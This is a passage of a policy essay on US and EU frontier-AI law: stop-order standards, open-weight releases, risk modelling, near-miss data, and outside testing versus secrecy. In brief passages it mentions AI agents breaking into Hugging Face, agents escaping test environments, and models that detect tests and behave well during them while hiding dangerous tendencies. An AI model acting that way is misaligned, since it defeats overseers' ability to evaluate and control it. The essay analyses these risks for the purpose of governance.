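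Trahan may now accept overriding fewer state laws. Her new version would override only those less strict than the federal law, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

Democrats will control both houses in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so at least 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. In September Trump suggested that existing powers were enough. A federal stop power therefore looks unlikely before 2029 unless he changes his mind or something frightens both parties.

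### What "imminent" would catch

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft depend on the word "imminent". An imminent danger is ordinarily one about to cause harm, but the House bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster, it can be present today even if the disaster is years away. Read literally, the definition would let the secretary act against almost any catastrophic risk that exists now.

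A cautious court might not read it that way, since the word "imminent" would then do almost no work. Fathom seems to assume the ordinary meaning, because it asks for powers to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The choice makes a great difference:

| Threat | If the harm must be close | If the risk need only exist now |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Rarely covered, because nobody knows who is at work in which laboratory | Covered once a model gives material help |
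| Cyberattacks | Covered during a very large attack, perhaps too late | Covered if a single attack could plausibly be large enough |
| Loss of control | Covered when a model is already escaping | Covered if there is good evidence that it could escape |
| Harm by agents that nobody told to do it | Covered during a very large incident only | Covered if the agents could cause a disaster of that size |
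| Manipulation | Not covered | Not covered, unless it leads to one of the listed disasters |
| A seizure of power | Mostly not covered | Mostly not covered, and the government may be the danger |

A stop order, in the ordinary sense, fits hardly any of these threats well. A weapons project could take months, but the government would usually learn of it only near the end. A cyberattack can be over before a judge has reviewed the request for an order. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator access in under 13 hours, and an evaluator's 72-hour period would not have ended by the time they finished. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a duty in the AI Kill Switch Act that matters more in a case like this, because the developer's own engineers have to be able to stop the agents at once.

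The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* identifies a mismatch in the House bill. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so the government would see many small warnings, but it could "still only act on large events". That limit is overstated if the literal definition applies, but correct under the ordinary meaning. In the second case, an official could read three reports of agents escaping their test environments and have no power to order stronger containment.

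There is still a good case for a high standard. Stopping the hypothetical company with $100 million a day in revenue for the full 45 days of a provisional order would cost it $4.5 billion, and its customers would lose a tool they rely on. A low standard would also let a president punish companies he disliked. These are good reasons not to impose long, complete shutdowns on thin evidence, but they are weak arguments against an order to repair a sandbox within a week, or to keep one dangerous feature switched off while someone checks it. The House bill lets the secretary restrict part of a model's use, but only after meeting the same standard as for a complete halt.

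### When a release can't be undone

The problem with waiting for imminent harm is clearest with open-weight models. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model on Tuesday that could help a trained biologist make a new pathogen. Nobody is known to be planning an attack, and an attacker might need two years. On Monday, the harm isn't imminent in the ordinary sense. By Wednesday, thousands of people may have copies, and the developer can't do anything about the harm when it becomes imminent.

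The FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. An order would extend to modified versions of the model, which helps if the developer's partners are still distributing them. But it would not reach someone who has already downloaded the weights and is not acting with the developer or its affiliates.

The bill also does not require developers to pause before publishing weights. It treats the release of weights as a substantial modification that needs a public report, but the developer can publish the report with the weights. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who recognised the danger would have three days to tell the Commerce Department.

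A better test for irreversible steps would be how soon the government will lose its chance to prevent the harm, rather than how soon the harm will come. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it at any time, so the government may still have years to act after release. For open weights, the last chance is just before release. A compulsory version of the White House's 30-day review, limited to the most capable open models and with a published standard, would let the government decide while it can still prevent the harm. It would delay harmless releases by a month, which would be a real burden on researchers and small companies, but a much smaller one than a ban on open models.

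## Why it is hard to show that an obligation reduces a threat

A government that reviewed an open model for 30 days could learn a lot about what the model can do. To decide whether to hold the model back, it would also want to know how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe, and how much a delay or a safeguard would lower that probability. Nobody can yet estimate either well, and the same problem affects nearly every obligation in the frontier laws.

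### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold, such as Anthropic's CB-1, is a level of skill at which a developer must add safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable harm, stated as a probability and a severity. For biological weapons, it might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than one in 100,000. (The figures are invented.)

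If governments started checking every DNA order, the risk would fall even though the model's skill stayed the same. Better filters have the same effect. A capability test can therefore show that a model needs safeguards, but not that the safeguards are good enough.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of risk thresholds from older industries. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a safe landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

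Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they refer to the harm itself, but they don't trust current estimates of AI risk enough to rely on them. Estimating the risk is hard because there have been few incidents to learn from. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know how people use their models and governments know more about possible attackers. The paper recommends that companies set risk thresholds, use these to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

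Choosing capability thresholds requires a risk model, which links a capability to a harm and puts a number on each step between them. The Code similarly requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of the risk and to justify how their capability tiers keep it acceptable. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, they must also leave a safety margin based on, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been, but nobody has such a record for a catastrophe that has never happened.

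Risk thresholds also give developers a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to assess different steps of an attack, so that one estimates how much a model helps with acquiring a weapon and another estimates how much it helps with releasing it. That makes it harder for any one person to skew the overall estimate, but the safeguard is weaker if they all work for the developer.

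### A risk model for ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models for AI-assisted cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. Many of the researchers work at SaferAI. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario by combining an attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal group using ransomware against a small business.
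2. Divide the risk into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability of success, and the damage from a success. The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities for each stage of the attack.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers without useful AI, from crime data and case studies.
4. Choose a measure of AI capability. The researchers used two public tests, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws).
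5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by repeatedly drawing random values from the ranges that the experts gave.

The basic formula is:

expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 groups each try 20 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage with each success. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 10%, the total becomes $29.3 million, and if it raises each by 50%, $101.3 million. The added damage is nearly nine times as large in the second case, so modest disagreements about each factor can become a large disagreement about the total.

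The researchers used expert judgement mainly at the fifth step, because no data connect a test score with success in real attacks. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. It required 50 estimates from each expert, followed by a discussion and a second round. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer however hard the test problem was.

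For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, which human experts also assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The human estimates were also very skewed, with a few extremely bad outcomes pulling the average above at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes.

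In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data. Amateur phishing had the largest increase, although neither test measures skill at deceiving people. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

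Even perfectly accurate estimates from these models wouldn't show what an obligation achieves, because the models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. Filters, account bans and user vetting all work by reducing that access. The models also leave out any improvement in defences. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the AI. This would let analysts compare safeguards, but they would have to estimate that probability too.

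A commenter raised a more basic objection to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the team's shorter account. That account relies on experts' answers to narrow questions about each step, and the commenter thought they would do better if asked directly about total damage. Multiplying separate factors ignores that very profitable attacks attract more attackers, and that victims who lose too much money improve their defences. The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total wouldn't show where the risk comes from. They admitted that they hadn't compared the two methods.

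The commenter is probably right that agreement about each step can hide disagreement about whether these are the right steps. But a legislator choosing between obligations needs to consider the steps separately, because vetting customers and patching software affect different ones. The modellers hope to use both methods and investigate any large difference between the results, which would be better than relying on either method alone.

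### A standard that nobody has agreed on

The Code calls for risk modelling that is "at least state-of-the-art" but doesn't define the term. Jan and Charbel (2025) argued in a forum post that existing methods had severe flaws and that nobody had rigorously modelled many of the risks people had discussed for years. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that researchers often develop scenarios and numerical estimates separately, although a risk model needs both.

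Little had changed by September 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is. Three of the paper's authors had worked on the cyberattack models, so the criticism came partly from within the field.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) designed the six-step method to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they had tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. In their shorter account, they said they were taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

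A duty to use the best available method is weak when nobody agrees which method is best. A company can choose one that gives a convenient answer, and the European AI Office would find it hard to prove that the choice was inadequate. Jan and Charbel also see an opportunity, because anyone who improves the methods can, in theory, raise the standard that the Code requires without amending it. That is an advantage over a fixed list of methods, but the AI Office would first have to recognise the improvement, and a company could argue that its own method was just as good.

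For now, the estimates are more useful for finding where experts disagree than for deciding whether to release a model. A regulator can ask a developer which number in its risk model would have to change for the release to become unacceptable, and then ask for better evidence about that number.

### Ten quiet years

If no AI-assisted catastrophe happens in the ten years after a frontier law takes effect, supporters will say the law worked and opponents will say the threat was never serious, and the lack of a catastrophe will be consistent with both explanations.

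They would be weak evidence even if everyone agreed that the threat was real. Imagine that without an effective law there would be one catastrophe every 50 years on average, and with one there would be one every 100 years. The chance of ten quiet years is then 82% if the law does nothing and 90% if it works. Someone who started out undecided between these two possibilities would be only about 52% confident in the law after ten quiet years. Reaching 95% would take 294 of them. (The rates are invented.)

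American nuclear regulators faced a similar problem. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, they once relied on the argument that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers, so regulators had to argue that such accidents were very unlikely. To do that, they had to estimate the probability of an accident from hardly any past meltdowns.

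The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 got around this by dividing a meltdown into smaller failures of equipment and people, giving each a probability and calculating how they might combine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had found that apparently minor events contributed most of the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that year developed from such events. The Commission later set a limit of one in 10,000 per reactor-year on the probability of reactor core damage.

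The Commission also studies precursors, which are events at working reactors that could have led to core damage if something else had gone wrong, and calculates how close each one came. Precursors are much more common than meltdowns, so regulators can measure them even when no meltdown occurs. Near misses in aviation serve a similar purpose.

Koessler and colleagues recommend also collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm from AI. Suppose the invented example had 200 near misses for every catastrophe. There would be four near misses a year if the law did nothing and two if it worked. Counting them would typically give 95% confidence in about five years instead of 294.

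The number of near misses reported depends on how carefully developers look for them. If 100 near misses happen and developers notice 40% of them, the authorities hear of 40. If a new law then halves the number of near misses but also requires better monitoring, so that developers notice 80%, the authorities still hear of 40 and the law appears to have done nothing. Developers also need to report how much their agents are used, since a company that runs ten times as many agents will probably have more near misses even if each agent is safer. Aviation authorities can divide incidents by flight hours, and AI developers could report, for example, unauthorised entries per million agent tasks.

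It is hard to measure how close an AI incident came to catastrophe. When a reactor pump fails, engineers can list the other failures that would have to follow before the core melted. Jackson and colleagues note that this approach depends on specifying in advance how a system can fail, which people can't do for a general-purpose AI working in an open-ended environment. After the attack on Hugging Face, nobody could calculate how many further failures would have produced a catastrophe. Regulators therefore don't have a figure such as 200 near misses for each catastrophe, though it is the number they would most need.

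Experts have to fill such gaps with estimates for now. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends this by noting that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert estimates. The comparison is only partly fair, because nuclear experts can check many of their assumptions against decades of records from working plants.

Even common harms don't always have a good baseline. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A law that prevented a 20% increase would save about $100 billion, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the total. A survey repeated every year with the same method might still reveal a trend, because its errors could stay roughly constant, but it would not show whether the law had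 caused the change.

People also have to choose a baseline. Koessler and colleagues ask whether it should include current AI systems and, if so, whether to count the company's own or only its competitors'. If competitors' models count, ten developers with similar models can each say they added almost no risk.

### Keeping models secret, and letting outsiders test them

A safeguard against one threat can make another worse. The Code requires signatories to protect their models from theft, but also to let independent evaluators use the most capable version on the market and a version with the fewest safeguards, which an attacker would particularly want.

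Suppose each outside team has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous flaw that the developer missed and a 1% chance of leaking the model, independently of the other teams. (The numbers are invented.)

| Outside teams | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 49% | 3% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |

The first team adds 20 percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw, but the tenth adds fewer than three. Each team also adds roughly one point to the chance of a leak. If a leak would do five times as much harm as a missed flaw, the first team reduces the expected harm but the tenth increases it.

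The Code reduces this conflict by letting evaluators test the model remotely, at the developer's premises or on hardware the developer supplies, without taking a copy of its weights. However, tighter restrictions can make the tests less informative. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a score that multiplies the hours of testing by the testers' independence and level of access. Full access to the model's internals counts as 1, and prompt-only access counts as 0.2.

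On that scale, 1,000 hours of testing by fully independent outsiders who can only send prompts count as 200. If the developer's employees have full access but an independence score of 0.3 (an invented figure), their 1,000 hours count as 300. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, and the exact scores mean little. But they illustrate how a strict security rule could leave the developer's staff as the only people able to test a model properly.

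The right balance between secrecy and outside scrutiny depends on the threat. For biological weapons, a leaked model without safeguards could be disastrous, and outsiders can learn a lot by testing a model that stays on the developer's computers. For loss of control, outsiders may need to examine the model's internal activity and training, because a model that can detect a test may behave safely during it despite having a dangerous tendency. Keeping training methods secret from foreign governments may also keep them from the researchers most likely to notice that the training rewards deception.

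### Publishing what the tests found

Customers, rivals and legislators can check a developer's claims more easily if it publishes its test results, but attackers can read the results too. Suppose a report shows that a model gives reliable advice on four of the five steps in making a toxin. An attacker who reads it learns which model to use and which step he still needs help with. If the report includes a prompt that gets past the model's filters, he may not have to find one himself.

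The Code lets a signatory delay an evaluator's publication for up to 30 business days (about six weeks), or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Six weeks may be enough to repair a filter, but it probably isn't enough to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model, so the exception could justify delaying publication of the most serious findings for a very long time.

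Keeping a finding secret can also leave other companies exposed. Mehta points out that a jailbreak against one developer's agents may work on similar agents elsewhere before those developers have time to respond. The paper proposes a government clearinghouse that would pass reports to specialised groups of defenders, with enough detail to act on but without trade secrets. Each group would prepare a plan before any incident.

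This seems better than publishing everything or leaving the information with the developer. A developer could publish its general conclusion and a description of the test, and send the prompts and transcripts to the defenders. The public would still have to trust people who had seen more than it had. The proposal also begins as a voluntary pilot, because neither of the American agencies Mehta suggests for the job can require developers to report.

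### What experts think would work

When measurements are missing, regulators can ask experts. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination about 27 mitigations found in earlier research. The experts considered a broad range of the mitigations both effective and technically feasible. They emphasised outside scrutiny, testing for dangers before they cause harm, and transparency.

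The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It came out eight months before the final Code and long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. It also recorded what experts expected to work, since nobody had measured the effects. The experts approved of most of the 27 measures, which is little help to a regulator with only enough staff to enforce five.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a newer and smaller survey, asked experts about a single threat: worms, malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. The experts estimated the probability that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled if the AI capability in question became widely available, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. But they disagreed about which safeguards and release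 policies would reduce the risk most. No newer survey seems to have repeated the 2024 comparison across as many threats.

### Same facts, different rules

Better evidence would not settle every dispute about obligations. Suppose two legislators agree that, without a new rule, the next ten years carry a 2% chance of a large AI-assisted biological attack and a 0.2% chance of a permanent loss of control. Strict secrecy would make the attack less likely but leave fewer outsiders able to notice a model's dangerous tendencies. Wide outside testing would do the reverse.

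The legislators disagree only about how bad the two disasters would be. One thinks a permanent loss of control would be five times as bad as the attack. The other gives much more weight to future generations and thinks it would be 50 times as bad. Each legislator calculates a score by multiplying the chance of losing control by their own figure, 5 or 50, and adding the chance of an attack. Lower scores are better, and all the numbers are invented.

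| Rule | Chance of an attack | Chance of losing control | Score at 5 times as bad | Score at 50 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 2% | 0.2% | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Strict secrecy | 1% | 0.25% | 2.25 | 13.5 |
| Wide outside testing | 2.2% | 0.1% | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Secrecy, with a few vetted testers | 1.2% | 0.15% | 1.95 | 8.7 |

Between strict secrecy and wide testing, the first legislator will vote for secrecy and the second for testing. The second would even prefer no new rule to strict secrecy. Further tests of the model can't settle this disagreement, because the two already agree about what each rule would do. They disagree because one thinks losing control would be more than eight times as bad as the attack and the other doesn't.

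The compromise in the last row does better. The first legislator likes it best, and the second prefers only wide testing to it. Real compromises won't always work out so neatly, but it is worth looking for one before assuming the two sides must fight over a single rule.

In practice the legislators would probably disagree about the forecasts too. If the first legislator came to believe that losing control was ten times as likely under every rule, their scores would be the same. So an argument that sounds like a moral disagreement about future generations may really be about a probability nobody knows, or the other way round.

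Older industries have not agreed on these judgements either. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. They argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set such limits for AI.
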